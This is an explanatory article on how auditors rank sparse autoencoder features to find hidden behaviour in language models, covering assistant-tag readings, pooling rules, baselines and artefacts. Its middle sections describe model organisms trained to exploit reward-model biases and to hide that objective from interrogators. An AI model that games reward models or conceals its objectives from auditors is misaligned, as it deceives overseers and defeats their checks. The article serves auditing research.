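# Ranking sparse autoencoder features in model audits by assistant-turn activation, contrastive prompts and density

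## Why auditors rank features before reading them

A model audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in an AI system, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a government, or an objective that the system conceals when asked about it. An auditor can question the model and read its answers. An auditor who has the model's weights can also inspect the numbers that the model computes while producing an answer. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites those numbers as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature, and many features correspond to something a person can name, like the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in code.

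A dictionary for a large model holds tens of thousands or millions of features, which is too many for auditors to read. So they give every feature a score that is quick to compute, sort the features by that score, and inspect only the top of the list.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model holds one long vector of numbers per token. In Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, that vector has 8,192 entries; *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives this figure for Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same architecture. A single entry rarely means anything on its own. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) starts from the hypothesis that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of these vectors, and that it fits in more concepts than the space has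 dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. SAEs are meant to recover those directions.

It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder takes the model's vector $x$ and returns a much longer list $f(x)$ with one number per feature. The number $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on that token. The decoder multiplies each activation by the feature's direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original vector. (Many papers, *Gemma Scope 2* among them, say "latent" for the learned direction and keep "feature" for the concept it is supposed to match.)

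Accurate reconstruction alone would be easy and useless. With more features than dimensions, the network could copy $x$ by switching on thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to mean anything in particular. So training also puts a price on using features. Templeton and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}\rVert_2\right]$$

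where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second grows with the total activation. Their $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. A feature then stays on only where it reduces the error by more than it costs. Newer designs enforce sparsity more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps the K largest activations and zeroes the rest, and the JumpReLU autoencoders of *Gemma Scope 2* zero everything below a threshold that training sets separately for each feature.

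Almost every feature is exactly zero on almost every token. For the public Llama 3.3 70B dictionary, which reads layer 50 of the model's 80, Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* reports an average of 121 active features per token. Templeton and colleagues report fewer than 300, even for a dictionary of 34 million features. Their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's vectors, which is enough to be useful, but no ranking of features can cover the variance left unexplained.

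A feature's density is the share of tokens on which it fires. Density depends on the text, so researchers measure it on a fixed reference corpus. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) used 2 million tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web pages, for the Llama dictionary.

### How a feature gets its label

Training produces directions and numbers, but it doesn't name the features. To name a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature activates most strongly, and ask a language model or, less often, a person to write a short description, called a label, of what the passages have in common.

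The quality of feature labels varies a lot. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, hosts the Llama 3.3 70B dictionary with labels written by Google's small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Feature 33610 has the promising label "will not lie". Feature 45033 has the unhelpful label "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", and feature 44875 has no label. The feature pages draw on 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 1.28 million tokens, so a feature that fires once in a million tokens would have about one passage there to read.

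Even a good label describes the extreme end of a feature's range. Templeton and colleagues' best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge, but it also activates more weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of critical notes on their paper, objects that the text is usually unrelated to the Golden Gate Bridge when this feature fires, so naming it after its top examples gives "a false sense of security". This matters for an audit because the activations an auditor sees are often of middling strength.

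There is a second gap between a feature's label and the model's behaviour. A feature for lying might fire when the model only reads about a lie, and Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies differs from telling them. The usual test is steering, adding or subtracting the feature's direction while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) raised a feature for pirate speech while asking the model about the Andromeda Galaxy. The model answered in pirate talk and, at higher strengths, also got facts wrong. Steering takes several model runs per feature and someone to judge the outputs, so auditors tend to save it for features that already look interesting.

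### Where the assistant's turn begins

Several of the rankings depend on exactly which tokens an auditor looks at, and a chat has more tokens than its participants see. Before a chat model processes a conversation, software arranges it into one continuous string according to a chat template, which adds special tokens to show who is speaking. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the model replies "Paris." Under the template of Google's Gemma models, the string contains these pieces, in this order:

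| Piece of the string | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| A marker that opens a turn, then the word "user" | User's turn |
| The question about France | User's turn |
| A marker that closes the turn | User's turn |
| The opening marker again, then the word "model" | **Assistant tag**, the start of the assistant turn |
| "Paris." | Reply, the rest of the assistant turn |

The assistant tag is the pair of tokens in the fourth row. The assistant turn is the tag plus the reply. Llama's template has the same structure, but uses different markers and the word "assistant" instead of "model". The model processes the tag after the whole question and before it produces any of the answer.

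### The size of the search

Goodfire's sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B has 65,536 features. At one minute per feature, reading them all would take about 1,090 hours, or 27 forty-hour weeks. An auditor who reads twenty passages per feature and decides what they share would probably need longer. Goodfire's announcement does not give the feature count, but the analysis code in *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a LessWrong post, loops over 65,536 features. The 4.3 GB weights file for Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* is also the right size for two 32-bit matrices of 65,536 by 8,192.

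This is a small dictionary. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues trained three for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. About 65% of the features in the largest were "dead", meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. Reading the rest, nearly 12 million, would take one person about a century of full-time work. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) contains more than 30 million features across more than 400 autoencoders, with many likely duplicates. Its successor (Google DeepMind, 2025) came out in December 2025 and covers Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to 1 million features each. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* recommends the 64,000 or 256,000 size for general use, so an auditor who follows this advice faces a search at least as large as the one in Llama at each layer.

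*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* found that its small auditor models did poorly when they received more than about 50 feature descriptions at once. Today's larger models can take in far more text, and 65,536 labels at perhaps ten tokens each come to well under a million tokens. But the labels only show what the dictionary can express, and they are the same whichever model is under audit. Reading them all would therefore not help an AI auditor tell an honest model from a tampered one built on the same base. The two models differ in which features fire, where, and how strongly.

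Auditors who look only at the features that fire still have too much to read. With 121 active features per token, a 300-token reply contains about 36,000 non-zero activations. Many of these are the same feature firing repeatedly, but an auditor will want to examine more than one reply, so they need a rule for ranking the features.

### Five choices behind every ranking

The scores in common use look different from one another, but they all come from the same five decisions: which prompts to run, which tokens to read, how to pool the activations on those tokens, what to compare the result with, and which features to filter out. Let $A$ be the set of conversations an auditor runs and $B$ an optional second set for comparison. For a conversation $p$, let $T(p)$ be the token positions the auditor keeps, and let $x_{p,t}$ be the model's vector at position $t$. Then

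$$s_i(p) = \operatorname*{pool}_{t \in T(p)} f_i(x_{p,t})$$

$$r_i = C\big(\{s_i(p)\}_{p \in A},\ \{s_i(p)\}_{p \in B}\big) \qquad \text{for } i \in G$$

where $C$ is the comparison and $G$ is the set of features that survive the filter. The auditor sorts the features by $r_i$ and reads the top $k$.

- **Prompts ($A$, $B$).** A feature that stays silent on every prompt in $A$ cannot reach the top for being active, however important it is elsewhere.
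- **Tokens ($T$).** The options run from a single token of the assistant tag to the whole conversation.
- **Pooling.** Sum, mean or maximum. A feature that fires weakly on every token does well under a sum, and one that fires once but hard does well under a maximum.
- **Comparison ($C$).** Without a set $B$, this is just a sum or an average over $A$. With one, it can be a difference of means or a statistical test. $B$ might hold different prompts, different replies to the same prompts, or the same text run through an earlier version of the model.
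- **Filter ($G$).** The commonest kind removes features whose density is above some limit, since a feature that fires on everything says little about anything.

A simple ranking leaves several choices at their defaults. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) summed each feature's activation on the assistant token over all the prompts in one dataset and examined the top 20 features, with no comparison set. The LessWrong post specifies more of these choices. It used 3,573 pairs of replies in which one reply conceals a model's trained objective and the other admits it. It averaged each feature's activation over the reply tokens only, then ran a t-test on every feature. 43 features passed the p-value cut-off of about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is 0.05 divided by 65,536.

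The post's code departs from the formula by averaging the model's vectors and then encoding the average, whereas the formula encodes each token and then pools. The results can differ because the encoder sets low values to zero. A feature that fires strongly on one token but is well below its threshold on all the others can be zero in the encoded average. Two auditors who both report "mean activation over the response" could therefore get different shortlists if one averages before encoding and the other after.

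Ranking features takes little effort. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* lists an API call that returns the top-activating Llama features for any prompt, and the site's page for the dictionary can sort results by frequency, maximum activation or density. A bad ranking therefore mostly wastes the time an auditor then spends reading the wrong features.

### Looking for something, and looking for anything

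Features are easier to read when the auditor has a named target. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a study of strategic lying, picked features from a Gemma dictionary by searching labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation". *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) gave a language model a list of feature descriptions and told it to keep only those with strong and explicit signs of a user's gender. An auditor with a named target can write prompts that should bring the behaviour out and others that should not, which are natural choices for $A$ and $B$. The auditor can also quickly discard unrelated features, such as one about cooking.

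An open-ended audit has none of these advantages. Researchers study such audits using model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour, so that they can check an auditor's answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 of them from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, and gave an AI investigator various tools but no hint of what to look for. The SAE tool ran 50 generic prompts, took the 50 most active features at every token, and used a language model to discard positions where the features had no common theme. It gave the investigator little benefit. The paper lists three general reasons why a tool can surface good evidence and still not help, including that the investigator struggles to tell signal from noise. The SAE result covers one way of choosing features and one fairly small investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, so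 it doesn't show that every shortlist would fail.

Part of the trouble is that fifty generic questions may never elicit the behaviour an auditor is looking for. Some AuditBench behaviours, like flattery, appear in ordinary replies, but others appear only in particular contexts. Comparison prompts are also hard to write, because an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour can't write a prompt that differs only in whether it elicits that behaviour.

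I suspect the largest part is false leads, though, and rough arithmetic shows why.

Even if a ranking wrongly promotes only one feature in a thousand, a dictionary of 65,536 features will produce about 65 spurious entries. An auditor who knows what to look for can discard most of them by their labels. In an open-ended audit, features about chemistry, praise or national governments could all be traces of hidden behaviour, so the auditor has to follow up on each one.

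In some audits, the auditor knows what form the answer takes but not the answer itself. In another experiment in *Retrieval is Enough*, a language model reads descriptions of features from a model that hints at a secret word, and has to guess the word. The guesser knows that the answer is a single English word, which rules out most of what a feature could otherwise suggest. The AuditBench investigator, by contrast, had ten guesses at a behaviour that could have been almost anything.

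## Reading features at the start of the assistant's turn

An auditor who doesn't know what behaviour to look for still has to choose which tokens to read features from. One popular choice is the assistant tag. This takes one forward pass per prompt, and because the model doesn't generate a reply, the feature activations don't depend on which reply it samples.

### Why the tag is informative

A language model computes the probabilities of the next token from its final-layer vector at the current token. At the last token of the tag that opens the assistant's turn, that vector must therefore contain whatever determines the first word of the reply. It need not contain a plan for the whole reply, because the model can attend directly to the user's question when it writes later words.

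The position seems to hold information about more than the first word of the response. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) compares models at the last template token because it found "rich information about the model's subsequent response" there. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) provide causal evidence in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They ran Google's Gemma 2 2B base model and the chat model made from it on 512 conversations. At a middle layer, they replaced the base model's vectors on the template tokens with the chat model's. They then ran the combined vectors through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how much the predictions differed from the real chat model's.

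The KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree exactly, was 0.239 over full replies. That was as good as, or slightly better than, adding the most chat-specific half of 3,176 learned features at every token. So a handful of formatting tokens carries a large part, but not all, of what chat training changed. Minder and colleagues counted every template token, including the ones that open the user's turn, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the assistant tag.

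The tag also has the same wording in every conversation, so if a feature fires there after one question and not after another, the token itself can't be the reason. The difference could still come from the user's wording, because the vector at the tag depends on everything before it. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how Gemma 3 4B represents the character it is playing. They had assigned roles with the words "You are", so they rephrased that as "You're" or "Respond as" and dropped any template-token feature that no longer fired in at least 40% of samples.

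Researchers differ on which template token to read. Llama's template has five tokens between the user's message and the reply: a marker that closes the turn, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a blank line. Sheshadri and colleagues read "the assistant token", presumably the third of these. *Finding “misaligned persona” features* uses the last. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which looked for features related to refusal, uses the first. Danilov and colleagues read all five of the corresponding tokens in Gemma, and the choice mattered, since the final newline contributed 18 of the features they kept at layer 9, 83 at layer 17 and 90 at layer 22. Two audits described as ranking features "at the assistant tag" may therefore use activations from different tokens.

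### The replication of the auditing game

The best-documented use of the tag in an audit comes from the open-source replication that Sheshadri and colleagues published in December 2025. Earlier that year, Marks and colleagues had trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training in place of human judges. They had also trained it to hide that it was doing so, and had four human teams investigate it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B the same way and released the resulting model.

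The team trained Llama in three stages. The first used synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even where it is inappropriate, and Python code with variable names in an unidiomatic style. The team then trained the model to exploit the biases using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one reply in a pair over the other. They sampled six replies to each prompt, four of them under instructions to maximise reward, and paired the two that exploited the most biases, as the preferred replies, with the two that exploited the fewest. The model learned to exploit the biases in this data and five others that the team had held out.

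The last stage trained Llama to conceal its secret. Anthropic's Claude played an interrogator trying to extract a confession, and a further round of DPO rewarded Llama for replies that gave nothing away. Over 100 automated interrogations, confessions fell to almost none, even when the interrogator already knew the secret. Marks and colleagues had obtained information about the original model's biases in 1.2% of samples by making it write the user's lines, and in 11.4% by having it continue a third-person description of the assistant. Both methods revealed essentially nothing when the team tried them on the replication.

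So the team looked at features from Goodfire's public SAE. Unlike the SAE in the original audit, it had not been trained on the synthetic documents. They ranked features by their summed activation on the assistant token, using the DPO prompts as input. Feature 30277, one of the top 20, caught their attention.

On chat transcripts, feature 30277 fires on the tokens where the model exploits a bias, such as when it puts a country's population in brackets, writes a number with a pointless decimal place, recommends a film, urges the user to vote, or answers a question about contrasts with a compare-and-contrast list. These behaviours have almost nothing in common except that the synthetic documents list them all as things reward models like. The feature also fires on the documents, where it responds to descriptions of the biases and mentions of the fictional-sounding "Oxford Study" that supposedly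 discovered them. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a common mechanism behind the different behaviours.

In the original Llama, the same feature fires mainly on chemistry terms and other technical text, and also on text about machine learning, so its usual label would have been a poor guide.

This is an encouraging result. Questioning had failed, and a ranking that takes a few lines of code put a relevant feature among 20 candidates out of 65,536. But Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run an auditing game of their own, and they write that they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team uncover the objective. There are good grounds for that doubt:

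- They knew the answer. Someone who has read the list of biases can see at once what a bracketed population figure and a film recommendation share. A blind auditor would see a feature that fires on odd scraps of text.
- The tag only got the feature onto the list. All the evidence about its meaning came from reading where it fires in replies and documents.
- The prompts came from the model's own training data, which an outside auditor would rarely have.
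- They report no ranking for the original Llama on the same prompts. If feature 30277 was already in the top 20 there, its place on the list owes nothing to the hidden objective.

The missing baseline seems to me the most serious of these, because a great deal fires at the tag in any chat model.

### Features that fire before every reply

Write $t^*$ for the position of the assistant token. The replication's score for feature $i$ is then

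$$r_i = \sum_{p \in A} f_i(x_{p,t^*}) = |A|\; q_i\; m_i$$

where $q_i$ is the share of prompts on which the feature fires at the tag and $m_i$ is its average activation when it does. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 prompts. A feature that fires at strength 2 on all of them scores 2,000. A feature that fires at strength 20 on the 50 prompts that trigger a hidden behaviour scores 1,000 and ranks below it. The sum favours whatever the model does before every reply, which suits an audit for a pervasive habit and works against one for a rare trigger.

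Danilov and colleagues ran Gemma on 42,500 prompts. Most were emotional messages to the default assistant or to one of four assigned characters, and the rest were requests for stories. They recorded features at the five template tokens and at the pronouns "you" and "I". At layer 17, 31,357 features, nearly half the dictionary, fired in at least one of these positions, so reading only a few positions doesn't narrow the search much by itself.

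They then removed features that fired too rarely, fired about equally in all settings, followed the wording of the prompt, or had no consistent effect when steered. This left 225 features at layer 17. Several of these produce typical assistant behavior. When the researchers amplified them, role-play characters began to comfort the user, ask whether there were any questions, or say they were available to help. Another feature, at layer 9, made characters describe themselves as artificial. The comforting feature fired in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every character, including a dog and a factory robot. The emotional prompts probably inflate that figure, but a feature like this could easily reach the top 20 of a summed ranking even in an honest model.

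Features that fire on template tokens can still be informative, though. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models, on the base and chat versions of Gemma. Of the features that belonged only to the chat model, 40% fired mostly on template tokens. The chat-only features as a group include some quite specific ones. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences, with an activation of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and only 15.7 on "When are people scared?". Others respond to false statements by the user or to particular grounds for refusing a request. An auditor would want to see features like these, but they share the limited places in a ranking with features that fire before every reply.

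### Artefacts of very large activations

Some features rank highly for reasons unrelated to content. In many transformers, a few tokens have vectors with a handful of enormous entries, called massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that these activations produce nearly constant vectors that persist across layers and act like built-in parameters of the model. An SAE has to reconstruct these vectors too, and uses some of its features to do so.

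Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how much this can distort a shortlist. They trained SAEs on the same model from several random starting points and ranked the features by how much deleting each one hurt the model's predictions. If the top features reflected something real about the model, they should have appeared in every run. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. The mismatch came from features that jointly rebuild the one direction along which the massive vectors lie. Many different combinations of features can rebuild that direction, so each run learns a different combination.

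Their ranking was based on deletion rather than activation, so the numbers don't apply directly to the tag. A ranking by activation is probably susceptible to the same problem, since rebuilding a very large vector takes large activations.

How much this matters at the tag depends on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, 97% of the variance in the vectors lies along a single direction, but the share drops to 3% when the first position is excluded. That position holds a marker for the beginning of the text, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists SAE features that reach their maximum only on that marker. The assistant tag comes after the user's message, so a tag-only ranking in Llama should mostly avoid the problem, but a ranking over the whole conversation would not. The same reasoning doesn't apply to Qwen 2.5 7B, where the share is still 99.7% without the first position.

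When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without the beginning marker, the dominant direction still accounted for 91% of the variance after they excluded the first position, apparently because the massive activations had moved to other tokens. It is safer to leave the marker in when running the model and skip it when ranking features.

For a model like Qwen, the simplest check is to compare the length of the vector at the tag with that of vectors at ordinary tokens. If the tag's vector is many times longer, an auditor can drop the features that point along the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan did this for existing dictionaries by excluding every feature whose squared cosine similarity with that direction was at least 0.01. This removed 0.7% to 3.9% of the live features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 then recurred across runs.

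### What a comparison removes

Most of the clutter at the tag is there whatever the user asks and whether or not anyone has tampered with the model, so subtraction gets rid of much of it. An auditor can subtract the average activation on ordinary prompts, or run the same prompts through the untuned model and subtract that:

$$r_i^{\text{prompts}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p \in A} f_i(x_{p,t^*}) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} f_i(x_{p,t^*})$$

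$$r_i^{\text{models}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p \in A} \Big[ f_i(x^{\text{tuned}}_{p,t^*}) - f_i(x^{\text{untuned}}_{p,t^*}) \Big]$$

The two remove different things.

| Why a feature fires at the tag | After subtracting ordinary prompts | After subtracting the untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat format, persona, generic helpfulness | Mostly gone | Mostly gone, unless the tuning changed it |
| Topic or wording of the audit prompts | Remains | Mostly gone |
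| Massive activations | Mostly gone | Mostly gone |
| Hidden behaviour on some prompts only | Remains, if $A$ triggers it and $B$ doesn't | Remains, if $A$ triggers it |
| Hidden behaviour on every prompt | Gone | Remains |

The last row is the most worrying because a model that flatters everyone will also flatter on the ordinary prompts, so the first subtraction removes the evidence. Comparing with the untuned model avoids this problem, but that model isn't always available, particularly to an outside auditor of a commercial system. *Finding “misaligned persona” features* subtracted the untuned model's average vector at the last template token before ranking 131,072 features.

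Subtracting the untuned model has its own complication when the subject is a model organism. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 model organisms with their untuned originals on the first five tokens of random web text unrelated to the training. The average difference still often revealed what the model had been trained on. For a Qwen model that had come to love cats after training only on number sequences, the difference translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty". An AI investigator with access to these differences identified the broad training objective more than twice as often as one that could only chat with the models.

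The suspected cause is overfitting to training data that all shares one theme, and mixing in unrelated text removed most of the effect. The replication's first stage, training on synthetic documents about a single subject, resembles the training of several model organisms in the study. The study didn't test the replication's model or read the assistant tag, so it is a conjecture that feature 30277 scored highly partly because narrow training raised its activation on all text. A comparison with the original Llama on unrelated prompts would have shown whether it did. A company's ordinary training is much broader, so a hidden objective that arose there might leave no such constant trace at the assistant tag.

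### The tag or the first words of the reply

An alternative is to read features a few tokens later, once the model has started to answer. Minder and colleagues found that the base and chat versions of Gemma differ more than three times as much on the second to tenth tokens of a reply as they do across the whole reply. Their dictionary's features closed 78% of the gap between the two models on those early tokens, compared with 59% overall. If the behaviour under audit came from chat training, the opening tokens are a good place to look for it.

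*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports reading features at the assistant header. It found that the internal vectors that best separate harmful conversations from harmless ones are overwhelmingly at the header's tokens, with far less signal in the words of the reply. This held for Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and other model families. When the header was inserted again partway through a reply, the separation improved the later it was placed. An auditor could likewise insert the header after a paragraph or two of the answer and rank features there. However, the paper studied harmfulness and whole vectors, so the result may not hold for SAE features or subtler behaviours.

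Danilov and colleagues found two features at layer 9 of Gemma that separate the detached assistant from a model immersed in a character. Feature 4360 fires mainly on the last newline of the tag, in 7.7% of ordinary assistant samples and more than 90% of role-play samples, so a ranking at the tag favours it. Feature 133 stays active through stretches of the character's speech, covering between 21% and 43% of tokens, so a ranking over reply tokens favours it instead. Feature 133 also had the stronger effect on the text when the researchers steered with it.

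Neither the tag nor the first ten words of a reply would be enough to work out what the replication's model is doing. In one published transcript from the replication, the model explains photosynthesis correctly, restates a percentage as odds, and recommends a documentary only at the end. The tokens on which feature 30277 makes sense are scattered through the reply, so finding them requires reading all of it.

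Each assistant turn in a conversation has its own tag for the auditor to read, and later readings can differ from the first. When Danilov and colleagues gave both models emotional multi-turn conversations, Gemma entered the immersed state immediately, but Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns, so an auditor who read only Llama's first tag would have missed it.

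## Combining activations across a whole response

An auditor who uses activations from the whole reply, not just the tag, has to pool each feature's few hundred activations into one score before sorting the features. Different pooling rules can put different features at the top of the list, even with the same prompts, replies and dictionary.

### The pooling rules

For a reply of $n$ tokens, write $f_{i,t}$ for the activation of feature $i$ on token $t$. The four common scores are

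$$\text{sum}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{n} f_{i,t} \qquad \text{mean}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} f_{i,t}$$

$$\text{max}_i = \max_{t} f_{i,t} \qquad \text{share}_i = \frac{\#\{t : f_{i,t} > 0\}}{n}$$

Suppose a reply has 100 tokens. Feature A fires at 8.0 on one token and does not fire on the rest, while feature B fires at 0.5 on every token. A ranks first by maximum activation, but B ranks first by mean activation. The table adds feature C, which fires at 4.0 on ten tokens in a row.

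| Score | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | **50** | 40 |
| Mean | 0.08 | **0.5** | 0.4 |
| Maximum | **8.0** | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Share of tokens fired | 1% | **100%** | 10% |
| Highest ten-token mean | 0.8 | 0.5 | **4.0** |

The last row is a compromise that averages a feature's activation over every window of a fixed length and keeps the highest average. A feature scores well if it stays active for a phrase or a sentence anywhere in the reply. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists this method among its scoring rules for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal vectors.

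A feature's mean activation equals the share of tokens on which it fires times its average strength on those tokens. A feature that fires at 5.0 on ten tokens therefore has the same mean as feature B, though the two behave differently. Reporting the share alongside the mean distinguishes them.

Scoring features by their maximum activation favors those that detect single words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much of each top-ranked feature's total activation came from the 30 tokens that activate it most. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the features got more than half of their activation from those tokens. One occurrence of the right word is enough to give such a feature its full score under a maximum.

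Weak activations that recur can also be evidence, and taking the maximum discards them. *Latent Terms* (2026), which used SAE features to search document collections, found that summing gave slightly but consistently better results than taking the maximum, and gives this loss as the likely reason. Activation strength may matter less than expected. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) recorded only whether each feature had fired, and text classifiers built on those yes-or-no values beat classifiers built on the model's raw vectors. A yes-or-no score can't rank the features that fire in a single reply, because they all tie, but it can rank features over many replies.

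### Replies of different lengths

The sum and the mean rank features in the same order within a single reply, but not across replies of different lengths, because a feature that fires steadily has twice the sum in a reply twice as long. If a model writes longer answers when it flatters, every steady feature will have a higher sum in the flattering answers than in the neutral ones, including features for commas and common grammar. Maxima also tend to rise with length, since a longer reply has more chances to contain a spike.

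One check is to rank features by both summed and mean activations. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared feature activations on prompts with and without an added reminder, which made one set longer. It used sums, then repeated the analysis with means and reached consistent conclusions.

Auditors also have to combine scores across replies. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) took each feature's maximum over the tokens of a prompt, averaged those maxima over the prompt set, and kept the top 150 features. Under that rule, a feature that reaches 20 on one prompt in fifty and 0 on the rest scores 0.4, while a feature that reaches 2 on every prompt scores 2. Taking the maximum preserves the signal from a behaviour that occupies one token of a text, but averaging over prompts still dilutes the signal from a behaviour that appears in few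 of them.

### Averaging before or after encoding

The LessWrong study of concealment averaged the model's vectors before encoding them. To rank features over model completions, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) instead encoded each token and then averaged the activations.

Let $z_{i,t}$ be the encoder's value for feature $i$ on token $t$ before it applies $\sigma$. Everything before $\sigma$ is linear apart from a constant, so averaging the model's vectors has the effect of averaging $z$. The two calculations are then

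$$\text{encode first: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \sigma(z_{i,t}) \qquad\qquad \text{average first: } \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} z_{i,t}\Big)$$

For example, $z$ might be 3.0 on 10 tokens of a 100-token reply and −1.0 on the other 90. With a ReLU for $\sigma$, encoding first gives 3.0 on the 10 tokens and 0 on the rest, for a mean of 0.3. Averaging first gives (30 − 90) / 100 = −0.6, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the feature appears only on the list made by encoding first.

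With a ReLU, averaging first can never give the higher score, and the two methods agree only when $z$ doesn't change sign during the reply. With a TopK dictionary, averaging first can give the higher score. If the dictionary keeps the 128 strongest features per token, a feature that always ranks 129th scores zero on every token. It can still make the top 128 in the averaged vector, because the features ranked above it may differ from token to token and so have lower averages. Averaging first therefore loses brief signals but can recover faint, constant ones.

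The evidence favours encoding each token before taking the maximum. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) trained small networks to detect false statements by language models and placed the network either before or after the pooling step. Taking the maximum of the raw vectors did worse than averaging them in nine of twelve settings. When the network extracted features from each token first, the maximum did better in all twelve. Averaging scored nearly the same in both orders, but each network was trained on the kind of input it was tested on. Public dictionaries are usually trained only on single tokens, so this result may not carry over to them.

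### Dictionaries for whole turns

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, measured how much that matters. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model. One learned to reconstruct the model's vector at each token, as usual, and the other the average vector of a whole turn. They also trained a "nested" dictionary, which reserves half its features for averages. The error below is the squared distance between a vector and its reconstruction, divided by the vector's squared length, so a dictionary that always returned zero would score 1.

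| Dictionary | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

A per-token dictionary applied to averaged activations makes more than three times the error of a dictionary built for averages. The features it reports therefore describe what the model represented less accurately, and an auditor who averages first and then uses a public dictionary should expect some of the shortlist to be wrong for this reason alone. A turn-averaged dictionary applied to single tokens does far worse, with an error of 1.799, which is higher than the error from returning nothing.

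Der and colleagues think of averaging as a filter. Much of a token's vector records which word it is and what is likely to come next. This information changes at every position, so averaging mostly cancels it out and leaves what persists over many tokens, such as topic, tone and behaviour. In their main example, a reply gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the right answer is 88. The turn-averaged dictionary's top features included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and another for confidently stated numerical errors. The per-token dictionary, with activations summed over the reply, produced features for digits and place value but none for the mistake. The nested dictionary also produced a feature for the mistake.

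An auditor would want to catch this sort of failure, since no single word in the reply is wrong on its own. But Der and colleagues picked the example by hand for its contrast, and they don't show the same puzzle with a correct answer. If the model nearly always fails at these puzzles, a feature that responds to the puzzle would get the same label as one that responds to the failure.

They also ran larger tests on 2,000 turns. In one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as judge and had to pick a turn out of ten from the labels of its top features. It succeeded 95.0% of the time when per-token features were pooled by maximum, 87.0% when they were pooled by sum, and 73.9% with turn-averaged features. Pooling by maximum ranks the features for rare words higher, and rare words identify a text well.

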